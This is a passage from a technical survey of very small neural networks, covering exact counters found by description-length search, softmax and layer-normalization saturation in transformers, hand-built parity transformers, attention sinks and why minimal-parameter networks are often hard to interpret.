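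| Latest symbol | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for the end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| a number k | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| b number k, before the last | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| Last b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

The rows cover every step of every string in the language, for all k and n. The table therefore proves that the probabilities are correct to within one in a million for every n, which no finite set of tests could do. The training data was 500 strings, with n no higher than 22. With only 100 training strings, the search also produced a network that made no errors in the tests.

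This solution is readable, but it too uses a numerical trick. The output for the end of the string is always sigmoid(−15), about 0.0000003. This is negligible beside an output of 1, but after the last b the other two outputs count as 0, so the division turns it into a probability of 1. The trick takes only 13 bits for the −15 and 4 for the sigmoid. It depends on the output for b being exactly 0, which counting in whole numbers ensures. If that output were 0.000001, the probability of the end would drop to 23%.

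The same search found a network that adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time, starting with the lowest. It uses the carry design of Rumelhart and colleagues, but with a single pair of hidden units reused for every digit position. One unit adds the two digits and the carry, and the other halves the total and rounds down to get the next carry. The calculation needs only six weights: four 1s, 1/2 and −2. Lan, Geyer and colleagues prove the network correct for all pairs of numbers, although the training examples went no higher than 20.

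For comparison, they trained 84 kinds of standard recurrent network on each task. The best one scored 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ, but a network that never predicts the end of a string and gets everything else right would score the same. This is because the test strings had about 500 b's on average, and each string has only one end.

The result depends on a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe the network, as well as on the evolutionary search. When Lan, Geyer and colleagues ran the search on aⁿbⁿ without this penalty, it produced a network with 126 hidden units and 299 connections that assigned zero probability to some correct symbols in the test strings. With the penalty, it produced a network with one hidden unit and seven connections.

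### Would ordinary training keep an exact counter?

Training might miss the exact LSTM because the optimiser searches badly, or because the quantity it minimises favours other networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested the second possibility by comparing the hand-built LSTM with their best trained one. They varied the weights of each along two random directions and recorded the lowest loss they found:

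| Quantity to minimise | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Prediction error plus L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction error plus L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values, and both penalties have a coefficient of 0.1. Both strongly favour the trained network, because the exact one relies on large weights to saturate its gates, and the absolute values of those 16 weights alone sum to 2,413. Only description length favours the exact network. Prediction error alone barely distinguishes the two, and another trained network, run without early stopping, scored 0.357, slightly better than the exact one.

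In the region Lan, Chemla and Katzir plotted, description length also had its minimum exactly at the hand-built network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random change turns whole-number weights into long fractions, so an incorrect network with whole-number weights could easily be a minimum in its own neighbourhood too. The comparison between the two networks is more informative, though it cannot rule out a better network elsewhere. They acknowledge that their exploration was not exhaustive.

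In 2025, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* extended the comparison to six languages, starting its searches from networks that were already correct. For aⁿbⁿ, the starting network took 139 bits to describe. An evolutionary search that minimised description length kept it at 139 bits, while searches with L1 and L2 penalties ended with networks of 460 and 600 bits. Both of these larger networks gave zero probability to at least one correct symbol in the test set.

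Even so, the L1 network's average test loss was only 0.2% above the optimum. The test weights each string by how often it occurs in the language, and about two in 100 million strings have n above 50, so a failure at n = 73 barely affects the average.

Gradient descent also moved away from exact solutions. Training without a penalty lengthened the description of a correct aⁿbⁿ network from 274 bits to about 5,500, and L1 and L2 penalties did no better. The test loss rose by less than half a percent. Most of the extra bits encode the digits of weights that were short fractions before training changed them slightly.

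Minimising description length can also remove too much. It shortened a hand-built network for balanced brackets of two kinds from 579 bits to 327, but the test loss ended 2% above the optimum. It shortened another, for nested addition formulas, from 967 bits to 431 without raising the test loss.

The main obstacle to wider use is the amount of computation the search requires. Each evolutionary run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, whereas the gradient-descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. All the networks were small and recurrent, though *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) has since proposed description-length objectives for transformers.

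## Transformers that rely on softmax and layer-normalization saturation

A recurrent network can keep a count in its state, but a transformer has to collect information from all positions at once. Attention does this by averaging, with softmax weights that sum to 1. It singles out one token only when that token's score is far enough above the rest to saturate the softmax. Layer normalization can saturate too, because it divides a tiny difference by its own size, which makes it full-sized. The best-known example of both is a hand-coded transformer that computes parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones).

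### Selecting one token among n

Suppose that one of n tokens has a score g higher than the others, which all tie. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the calculation can use a score of g for the leader and 0 for the rest. Their exponentials are e^g and 1, and the leader's weight is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^−g)

For a weight of 99%, (n − 1)e^−g has to equal 1/99, which gives g = ln(99(n − 1)).

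| Number of tokens | Lead needed for a weight of 99% | Weight if the lead stays at 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 9% |

The required lead grows slowly with input length, but a trained network's weights are fixed, so it usually cannot raise its scores to match. Veličković and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that if all scores stay between two fixed limits, every token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n. They trained a network on sets of up to 16 items and found that its attention spread more evenly across the items in larger sets.

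Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed how this causes errors in the simple task of deciding whether a string of bits starts with a 1. Networks trained on strings of about ten bits did little better than guessing on strings of 1,000. In a one-layer model of the task, the first token's attention score is higher than each other token's by c, and every token adds to the output for its own symbol in proportion to its attention weight. In a string of n tokens, the others can together outweigh the first once n − 1 exceeds e^c. When c is 5, that happens at about 150 tokens.

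They fix this by multiplying every score by ln n. A lead of 1 then becomes ln n, and since e^(ln n) = n, the first token keeps about half the total weight at any length. With this change, networks trained on short strings reached perfect accuracy on strings of 1,000 bits. The change also improved a translation system trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens. On longer sentences, its BLEU score, which measures agreement with human translations on a 100-point scale, rose from 11.4 to 12.4.

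### Weights that grow during training

Scores are products of queries and keys, so doubling the weights that produce both makes every score four times as large. Among 1,000 tokens, one whose score is 3 above the rest gets only 2% of the attention, but one whose score is 12 above the rest gets more than 99%. Larger weights therefore push attention towards a single token, and training tends to enlarge them.

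In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 saved versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of its parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares, grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The parameters' relative sizes stabilized, so later training mostly scaled them up. The researchers proved that if all parameters keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches its saturated version, which they define as the limit of its output as all parameters are multiplied by an ever larger constant. In that limit, a sigmoid becomes a step, and attention selects the token with the highest score or averages over tokens that tie for it.

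One test of how close real models come to saturation multiplies all the parameters by 1,000 and compares the internal vectors before and after. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for the language models T5 and XLNet, and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Transformers with 38 million parameters, trained on two small language-modelling datasets, had a similarity of 1.00. Untrained models were near 0, except for T5.

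In the saturated versions of the small models, most attention heads either attended to about one position or spread their weight over about 41, the average number available to them. Selecting and averaging are the two operations that designers of hand-coded transformers use most, and these models learned both through training. The measurement is limited, though, because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still lead to different predictions.

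### Heads that do nothing

An attention head's weights sum to 1 even when no token contains useful information, and the network adds the resulting weighted average of the tokens' values to the vector at the current position. The head can still leave that vector almost unchanged by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value is close to zero.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found heads that behave this way in BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. The heads attended almost entirely to full stops, commas and the marker that separates sentences. In a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as tokens, the heads attended to uninformative patches, such as those in the background.

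An attention head that does nothing has side effects elsewhere in the network. If one token's score exceeds those of 999 others by 11.5, the others together still receive 1% of the attention weight. Reducing that share tenfold takes a further lead of 2.3, and removing it would take an infinite lead. The gradient therefore never quite reaches zero, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. But layer normalization keeps the inputs to attention within a moderate range, and a single entry can stand out only if it is far larger than the others before normalization. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, the preceding feedforward layer therefore learns to produce enormous values. In two of BERT's last layers, more than 97% of the extreme values occurred at separators and punctuation.

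They tested this explanation by giving heads an easier way to do nothing. One change, clipped softmax, replaces each weight p with 1.03p − 0.03 and sets negative results to zero. Any weight below about 2.9% then becomes exactly 0, and a head can switch itself off simply by spreading its attention evenly over enough tokens. The other change multiplies the head's output by a gate, a sigmoid that depends on the current token. They trained each model from scratch and recorded the largest activation at the output of the attention layers:

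| Model | Ordinary softmax | Clipped softmax | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 735 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
| OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters | 340 | 63.2 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer | 359 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

The extreme values shrank in every case, which is good evidence that heads needed them to do nothing. Allowing weights of exactly 1 made little difference, as expected if only the zeros matter. The models performed about as well as before or slightly better, except OPT with clipped softmax, which got worse for reasons Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain.

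*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a head must act only when a trigger token appears. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token, called an attention sink, at every position without a trigger. A version with ReLU in place of softmax solves the task without a sink. The e^80 anchor in one of the hand-coded adders probably also works as a sink.

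Gates remove most sinks from much larger models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates to models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. On RULER, a test of long inputs, the gated models scored more than 10 points higher when the inputs were longer than those in training.

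A closed gate is a saturated sigmoid, so the network still relies on saturation. However, an input of −4.6 closes the gate to 1% regardless of the number of tokens, whereas the lead that softmax needs grows with the length of the text. One gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters to the 15-billion-parameter model, and gave most of the improvement in prediction that Qiu and colleagues got from gating every entry separately, which added 201 million.

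### Layer normalization as an amplifier

In practice, layer normalization subtracts the mean and then divides by √(variance + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. For the vector (d, −d), the mean is 0 and the variance is d², so the first entry becomes d/√(d² + ε).

| d | Result with ε = 0 | Result with ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.30 |
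| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.03 |

With ε = 0, the result is 1 for every positive d and −1 for every negative d, which makes a perfect switch without large weights. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, layer normalization multiplies differences by at most 1/√ε, or about 316, so it cannot scale very small differences up to ±1.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other and using layer normalization to amplify the difference. Normalization acts on the whole vector, so large entries elsewhere can keep the difference small. In (0.001, −0.001, 1, −1), the two large entries bring the standard deviation to about 0.71, and the 0.001 becomes only 0.0014. The cookbook therefore first uses the feedforward part to clip every entry to the size of the difference. Normalization also amplifies errors. An error of −0.002 would turn a difference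 of 0.001 into −0.001, which normalization would then enlarge into a strong signal for the wrong answer.

Normalization can help trained networks find something in a long input. As attention spreads over more tokens, its outputs become more alike, and normalization restores some of the difference between them. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) reports results from two retrieval tasks in which networks trained on up to 16 tokens were tested on up to 16,384. Over 100 training runs, normalizing the attention output consistently improved accuracy on the longer inputs.

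Layer normalization interferes with counting because the answer is the size of a number, and normalization discards sizes. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) describes a 2023 study that identified both layer normalization and softmax averaging as obstacles to counting. Without either one, a small transformer counted correctly on inputs larger than those in its training data.

### How little one bit can matter

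A recurrent network can compute parity with a single stored bit, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. Transformers are more limited on such tasks. Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that changing any one symbol except the last in an n-symbol input changes a transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by n.

If all scores lie between −A and A, no token in an input of n tokens can have a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). Changing one symbol therefore has only a small effect on the averages at other positions. The feedforward part can enlarge that effect only by a limited factor, and the number of layers doesn't grow with input length. However, the constant e^(2A) can be huge. For A = 5, the limit is about 22,000/(n − 1), which doesn't restrict the weights at all for inputs shorter than 22,000 tokens.

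Flipping any bit of a string reverses its parity. As the string length n grows, however, the network's outputs for two strings that differ in one bit become almost identical, and the probabilities it assigns approach 1/2. The cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, approaches one bit per string, the same as for a coin toss. The network can still classify every string correctly, for example by giving odd parity a probability of 0.5001 for odd strings and 0.4999 for even ones. Layer normalization with ε = 0 removes this limit because it can amplify small differences without bound.

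### A transformer for parity

Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that gives the right answer at every length. Each input string starts with a marker token at position 0. Let n be the number of tokens, including the marker, and k the number of ones.

1. The vector at position i records whether the token is a 0, a 1 or the marker. It also contains i/n, and an entry that is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.
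2. The first attention layer gives every token the same weight. Averaging the entries for ones gives k/n, and averaging the entries for the marker gives 1/n.
3. At each position, three ReLU units compute ReLU(k − i − 1), ReLU(k − i) and ReLU(k − i + 1), all divided by n. The network adds the first and third and subtracts twice the second. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
4. In the second attention layer, one head prefers odd positions and the other prefers even ones. The network subtracts the second head's average from the first. The difference, s, is positive if position k is odd and negative if it is even.
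5. A sigmoid turns s into a probability, which is above 1/2 exactly when k is odd.

For the string 10110, n is 6 and k is 3. The third step gives:

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | marker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three ReLU units, in sixths | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Combined, in sixths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network marks the position whose number equals the count and checks whether that number is odd. The token at that position is irrelevant. This solution is readable, and without layer normalization it has only 23 non-zero weights, excluding the position entries.

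But its margin is tiny. When n is even, s is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads attend to their preferred positions. In the example, c = 1 gives s = 0.042 and a probability of 0.511. For n = 1,000, |s| is at most 0.000002. Once n exceeds 4,096, float32 rounds the probability for an odd string to exactly 0.5, although the sign of s could still be right. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, every answer was correct.

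Chiang and Cholak used layer normalization to amplify the network's output and make it more confident. They gave every entry a partner with the opposite sign, so the mean is always 0. An added layer then sets every entry except s and −s to 0 before a final normalization. With ε = 0, the output has the same size for every string length n, and a last weight can make the cross-entropy as small as desired. With ε above 0, the cross-entropy approached one bit as the strings got longer.

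### Why training does not find this solution

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on parity, with the same number of layers and heads as the hand-coded network and the same position entries. None of the many settings they tried worked. To see why, they varied only the weight that produces k/n in the hand-coded network. Its correct value is 1, and as they moved it away from 1, the cross-entropy rose and fell rapidly.

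The ruler explains these swings. If the weight is 0.2% too large, the network counts 501 ones in a string that has 500 and gives the opposite answer. At 0.1% the count is 500.5, so the signal is split equally between an even and an odd position and s is close to 0. At 0.4% the answer is right again. If an optimiser starts some distance from 1, the slope keeps changing direction and does not lead it there.

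Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that any transformer for parity has a similar problem. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. Average sensitivity is 1 for reporting the first bit, proportional to √n for majority (whether more than half the bits are ones), and n for parity, the highest possible value.

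Their first theorem relates sensitivity to two properties of the network. One is a constant C that depends on the weights and grows exponentially with some of them. The other, which they call blowup, is the product of the largest amplification factors of the successive layer normalizations. Apart from a small correction, C times the average squared blowup must be at least the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). For parity this lower bound is √(n/log n), which grows without limit, so longer strings require larger weights, stronger amplification or both. The bound does not grow with string length for reporting the first bit or computing majority.

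The second theorem concerns small random changes to the parameters of a network that answers 1 or −1. Hahn and Rofin measure the squared change in the output, averaged over strings. For parity, if the network's vectors are wide compared with its number of layers, this average is close to 1 or higher once the strings are long enough, however small the parameter change. A network that always answered 0 would have an average squared error of 1. Good solutions are therefore isolated points, surrounded by networks that compute much less sensitive functions. This happens because a small change in the weights disturbs the tiny differences that layer normalization enlarges.

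These theorems describe the limit of very long inputs. They apply to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and they do not predict what an optimiser will do before that limit is reached. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that the sensitivity of multiplication and median-finding also grows in proportion to input length, so parity is not the only function with this difficulty.

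### Parity without layer normalization

The first theorem does not rule out using large numbers in place of amplification. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) built a four-layer transformer that does this without layer normalization. Its position entries do not depend on the length of the string, whereas Chiang and Cholak's i/n requires knowing n in advance. They also proved that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at all lengths, because its average sensitivity can grow only slightly faster than √n.

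This network also compares 1/k with the positions, but it uses a saturated softmax to find position k. The score at position i falls as the squared difference between 1/i and 1/k grows, so it is highest at i = k. For the positions next to k, the squared difference is only about 1/k⁴. The network multiplies it by roughly n¹⁰, so the score at position k exceeds every other score by at least the order of n⁶. Nearly all the attention then goes to position k, where the value is 1 if k is even and −1 if k is odd.

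A lead proportional to ln n would be enough to select one token. The network's numbers are much larger because it computes its scores from two terms of order n¹⁰/i that almost cancel. Near the end of a string these terms are of order n⁹, so a lead of order n⁶ requires them to be accurate to about one part in n³, ignoring constant factors. For 1,000 bits that is one part in a billion, which is beyond float32's precision. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that the position entries grow only as a power of the position, which makes practical lengths possible, but in float32 rounding error would become a problem at much shorter lengths than overflow. They constructed the network as an existence proof and did not train one.

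### What trained networks do with parity

Transformers can learn parity when all the strings have the same short length. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on fixed lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random initializations for each, and kept the runs that succeeded. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured how much the output changed. For parity, the change increased steadily with length. For three other functions (majority, the first bit, and the average of all the bits), the change was orders of magnitude smaller and barely increased with length.

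Hahn and Rofin also followed 39 successful training runs on strings of 25 bits. The error stayed high for a long time, then dropped suddenly just as the solution became much more sensitive to noise. The amplification by layer normalization jumped slightly. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and the amplification grew exponentially to compensate, as the first theorem predicts. Amplification by layer normalization therefore occurs in trained parity networks as well as in hand-coded ones. Hahn and Rofin did not trace how their networks reach the answer, so there is no evidence that any of them marks position k on a ruler.

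Trained transformers still don't generalize reliably to longer strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that they generalized to new lengths on several counting and majority tasks, with accuracy above 96% for majority in one set of tests. Transformers with the same design and training set-up failed on parity tasks.

Parity becomes easy for a transformer that can output intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step combines the previous answer with one new bit, so its sensitivity does not grow with input length. These networks tolerated noise well even at lengths of about 300. The recurrent solution works the same way, except that it stores the previous answer in the hidden state.

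A network can also learn to keep such intermediate results inside its layers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a simplified four-layer transformer that computes the parity of 16 bits in a string of 30. In the first of four training stages, the examples showed all the intermediate results, which were the parities of pairs of bits, then of groups of four, and so on up a tree. Each later stage began by hiding half of the remaining results, and the error rose briefly before falling back to almost zero. By the end, the network received only the input bits and was right on every validation example.

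Each layer of the trained network attends almost entirely to two positions, which hold the two halves of the group whose parity it is computing. The saturated softmax produces a readable solution, a tree of XOR operations visible in the attention weights. But the network learned this tree from examples that showed each step, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training would find it. Doubling the number of bits would also require another layer.

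### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to find out how much ordinary language models depend on it. They still subtracted each vector's mean, but divided by a fixed average standard deviation instead of the vector's own. Replacing every normalization at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little more after each replacement.

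Without layer normalization, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with a loss of 2.51 on ordinary web text, compared with 2.48 for a copy that kept it and had the same extra training. GPT-2 therefore hardly needs layer normalization to amplify anything in typical text. On a broader collection of texts, the average loss rose to 130, but the median barely changed. A very small number of passages caused the increase, probably because the model became extremely overconfident on them.

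Removing the normalization, which replaced its varying divisor with a fixed one, eliminated the error in a standard method for estimating how much each attention head contributes directly to the model's prediction. In the original small GPT-2, these estimates were off by 49% on average, because every head's contribution also changes the number by which normalization divides all the others. Attribution patching, another common interpretation method, did not improve.

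The trained models did make some use of the variable divisor. In the medium-sized GPT-2, three units in the last feedforward part have large weights but raise or lower the scores of all possible next words about equally, so they can affect the model's confidence only by changing the size of the vector, and with it the divisor. Disabling them made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version without normalization. Training had found a way to adjust confidence through layer normalization, which is nearly the opposite of using it to amplify.

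In the original medium-sized model, the vector at the first position reached a length of about 3,600, while without normalization it stayed between 300 and 500. This fits the account of Bondarenko and colleagues, in which extreme values arise because they have to pass through a normalization. The do-nothing heads mostly remained, however. The share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, and the model still had a softmax whose weights had to sum to 1.

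## Why the fewest parameters do not give the most readable network

Twelve of the best-documented small networks differ widely in their size, the precision they need and how well anyone can explain them:

| Task | Parameters | Main trick | Precision needed | Origin | How much is explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit any list of values | 1, plus a block length | Data in the digits | Grows with the data | Hand-coded | All |
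| Add ten-digit numbers | 5 | Digits as angles, saturated attention | Low | Hand-coded | All |
| Add ten-digit numbers | 36 | Whole sum in one activation, cancellation | About 35 bits | Hand-coded | All |
| Parity of a bit string | 23 non-zero | Marking the position that equals the count | Margin shrinks with the square of the length | Hand-coded | All |
| Second-largest of two numbers | 10 | Nearly equal coefficients | Agreement to 11 bits | Trained | All |
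| Symmetry of six bits | 17 | Place-value weights that cancel | Low | Trained | All |
| Count aⁿbⁿ exactly | 1 hidden unit | Whole-number steps | Low | Trained, with a penalty on bits | All |
| Count aⁿbⁿ up to a limit | about 16 | Two matched rates | Grows with n | Trained | The method, but not its exact limit |
| Match brackets | 2 states | Steps of 0.04 | A 1% error can matter | Trained and pruned | The counter, but not the second state |
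| Add ten-digit numbers | 57 | Digits on an arc, shared matrices | Neighbouring scores 0.9% apart | Trained | Digits and attention, but not all of the carry |
| Add 8-bit numbers | 422 | Place-value weights and waves | Margin of 0.008 for the top digit | Trained | Most of the first layer |
| Second-largest of ten numbers | 432 | Running maximums | Unknown | Trained | 5 of 16 units |

All four hand-coded networks have complete explanations, but only three of the eight trained ones do. Hand-coded networks naturally come with an explanation, because someone had to work out the method before choosing the weights. The tasks also vary in difficulty, so the fairest comparisons are between networks that perform the same task.

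The carry design for adding 8-bit numbers and the exact counter for aⁿbⁿ are smaller than their less readable counterparts, and the hand-coded network for finding the second-largest of two numbers is the same size as the trained one. The readable design needs more parameters only for finding the second-largest of ten numbers. Small, readable networks therefore often exist, which leaves the question of why reducing the number of parameters so seldom leads to them.

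### Digits and constants that nobody counts

In a parameter count, 2 and 0.6283185307 each count as one parameter, although the second has many more digits. Boué's formula has only one parameter, even when that parameter has thousands of digits. Someone who minimises the number of parameters therefore has no reason to prefer short ones, and the resulting network can rely on the digits of its weights to do what its structure would otherwise do.

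This explanation fits the 10-parameter network from ARC. Weights of 1 and −1 would work exactly, but the parameter count did not favour these shorter numbers, and the trained network relies on two pairs of coefficients that agree to 11 binary digits within each pair.

Ganesan's five-parameter adder does not depend on precise parameter values. Its scoring formula would still select the right digit every time if 2π/10 were replaced with 0.63, and the other parameters need no more precision than that. The network is small because a cosine and a position code with a period of 11 perform much of the computation. The contest run by Papailiopoulos leaves such codes out of the parameter count, a convention that goes back to the original transformer paper.

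In both cases, the computation moved into something the parameter count does not include. The effect on readability depends on what that something is, since a cosine that acts like a clock face is much easier to understand than a coincidence in the eleventh binary digit.

### One weight with several jobs

Sharing weights reduces the count further. The 57-parameter adder uses one matrix for three purposes and one set of weights for all three normalization steps. An earlier version had separate weights at those steps, and Zarechnev measured similarities of only 0.45 to 0.67 between them, which suggests that the steps functioned somewhat differently.

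Copying a shared matrix does not change what the network computes, so a reader can give each use its own copy and perturb one copy at a time. But the matrix's values are a compromise between several uses, so they do not show what any one use requires.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyses a one-layer transformer that was not built to be as small as possible. The transformer computes the digits of the answer in separate streams, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. It has more machinery than the smallest adders, but a person can study each stream on its own.

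Sharing weights does not make a network harder to read when the weights do the same job in each use. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, which makes the exact counter easier to read because one rule covers the whole string.

Very short computer programs reuse their parts in a similar way. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that finds the shortest sequence of machine instructions for a given function by trying all sequences in order of length. One of the functions returns 1 for a positive number x, −1 for a negative one and 0 for 0. A compiler produced nine instructions and clever programmers could manage with six, but the search found a version with four. It uses the carry flag, a single bit that stores the overflow from a calculation, first to record whether x is negative and later whether it is non-zero. The first instruction doubles x, which moves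 its sign bit into the flag. The second subtracts another register and the flag from that same register, leaving −1 there if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third negates the doubled x to set the flag unless x was 0, and the program ignores the negated number itself. The fourth doubles the other register and adds the flag, giving −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x. None of the four instructions contains a constant, so a minimal solution can be puzzling even when no information is hidden in the digits of a constant.

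### Extra units for named results

Readable designs often use units to compute intermediate results that have a simple description. For example, ARC's hand-coded network for ten numbers is larger than the trained one because it computes all ten leave-one-out maximums.

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street allows a more exact comparison. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a network that ends by checking whether 16 bytes match 16 stored ones. For a byte v and a stored byte x, three ReLU units receive v − x − 1, v − x and v − x + 1, and the output unit gives them weights of 1, −2 and 1. The weighted sum is 1 if the two bytes match and 0 otherwise. The output unit has a bias of −15, so it turns on only when all 16 bytes match.

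This check uses 48 units. The method of the 1986 symmetry detector would need only two, because it could pack the bytes into two numbers, using place values of 1, 256, 256² and so on, and test whether the numbers are equal. But each number would be 128 bits long, more than twice as many bits as float64 can hold exactly. The 46 extra units make the check readable and keep its weights small.

Pruning a network to minimize its parameter count does not reward readability. *Sparsity and interpretability*, a LessWrong post, gives intuitions both for and against the idea that sparser networks are easier to interpret. However, computing an intermediate result that has a name does not always add parameters. For example, a binary adder is smaller when it computes a carry.

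Engineers usually keep a system understandable by dividing it into parts and restricting how the parts interact. Thompson (1996) did neither in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He let a genetic algorithm choose the 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any external components. The algorithm tested every candidate on the real chip and bred the next generation mainly from the best ones. The final circuit, from generation 5,000, appeared to work perfectly and used only 32 cells. Some cells with no wired path to the output still mattered, perhaps because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range in which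 it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

The circuit relied on physical properties of the chip that its 1,800-bit configuration does not describe. The configuration had no room for information hidden in extra digits of precision.

### Margins that the test does not require

A network that picks the highest-scoring digit gets the same mark whether that digit leads by 19% or by 0.9%. Litzenberger wrote that he cared only about the order of his output scores. The adder contest does not require every answer to be right, and a trained network with 95 parameters qualified with 99.03% accuracy, or about 97 wrong answers.

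Lenient tests are a better explanation for why fragile solutions survive than for why solutions are hard to read. The parity transformer has a tiny margin but is easy to describe, and the five-parameter adder passed the contest's test with a wide margin.

Small errors make it harder to check an explanation by testing. Massalin tried each candidate program on a few values, such as −1,000, 0 and 456, then on every whole number from −1,024 to 1,024, and inspected by hand those that passed. None of these had turned out to be wrong. An incorrect sequence of exact instructions usually fails quickly, but a network with slightly inaccurate weights can pass many tests before it fails, as the best trained LSTM for aⁿbⁿ did.

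### Unreadable or only unfamiliar?

Some minimal solutions may be hard to read only because they are unfamiliar. Place-value weights look arbitrary until someone recognises them, as Primozic found with his adder. Massalin's four instructions look just as strange but can be explained in a paragraph.

There is good evidence for this view. Massalin noticed that certain short sequences kept recurring. One extracts the sign of a number and appears in the programs for sign and absolute value. Another selects one of two values and appears in the programs for minimum and maximum. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms. The small adders also have idioms. Six of the 21 hand-coded entries on the leaderboard select the output digit with a parabola, so a reader who has worked through one of these networks already knows part of the next. Seven of the twelve networks in the table have complete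 explanations, and nearly all of those explanations involve a numerical trick.

Recognising the trick does not fully explain the other networks. A reader can easily learn to spot the running maximums in ARC's 432-parameter network, but they do not explain why its accuracy is 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%. The counter in the bracket network is easy to see, but the purpose of its second state is still a guess. Thompson could identify the unwired cells that mattered but could only suggest how they acted.

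Massalin's programs leave no such gap because they are exact. The carry flag is either 0 or 1, so a reader who knows what each instruction does has nothing left to explain. A weight that is almost 1 leaves a small error. A reader can learn to recognize an idiom through study, but needs a calculation to know when such errors change the answer. ARC managed that calculation for 10 parameters but not for 432. Large networks have the same problem, and a low parameter count does not remove it.

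### Did the designers supply the tricks?

The designers supplied everything in the hand-coded networks and part of the answer in some trained ones. Primozic's adder has a built-in wave-shaped activation function, and Zarechnev's has a built-in digit arc. These networks are therefore weak evidence that training produces waves or circles by itself.

Other tricks appeared without that kind of help. The 1986 symmetry detector and the networks that count with two matched rates used ordinary sigmoid units. ARC's smallest network has only plain ReLU units, but it still depends on nearly equal coefficients.

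The components do not determine the method either. Primozic's activation function produced waves in the adder but ordinary logic gates in several of his pruned recurrent networks. The cells in Thompson's chip were meant for logic, but the evolved circuit used them as analogue components. Training many networks of the same size on the same task, with both ordinary and unusual activation functions, would show more directly how much each method depends on the components.

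## Which measure of smallness favours readable solutions

AdderBoard ranks networks by their number of parameters, but a network can be small in other ways. Six measures cover most of the cases so far:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Parameters | All entries in the tables of weights and biases, including zeros |
| Non-zero weights | Only the entries that affect the calculation |
| Distinct values | The different non-zero numbers among the entries |
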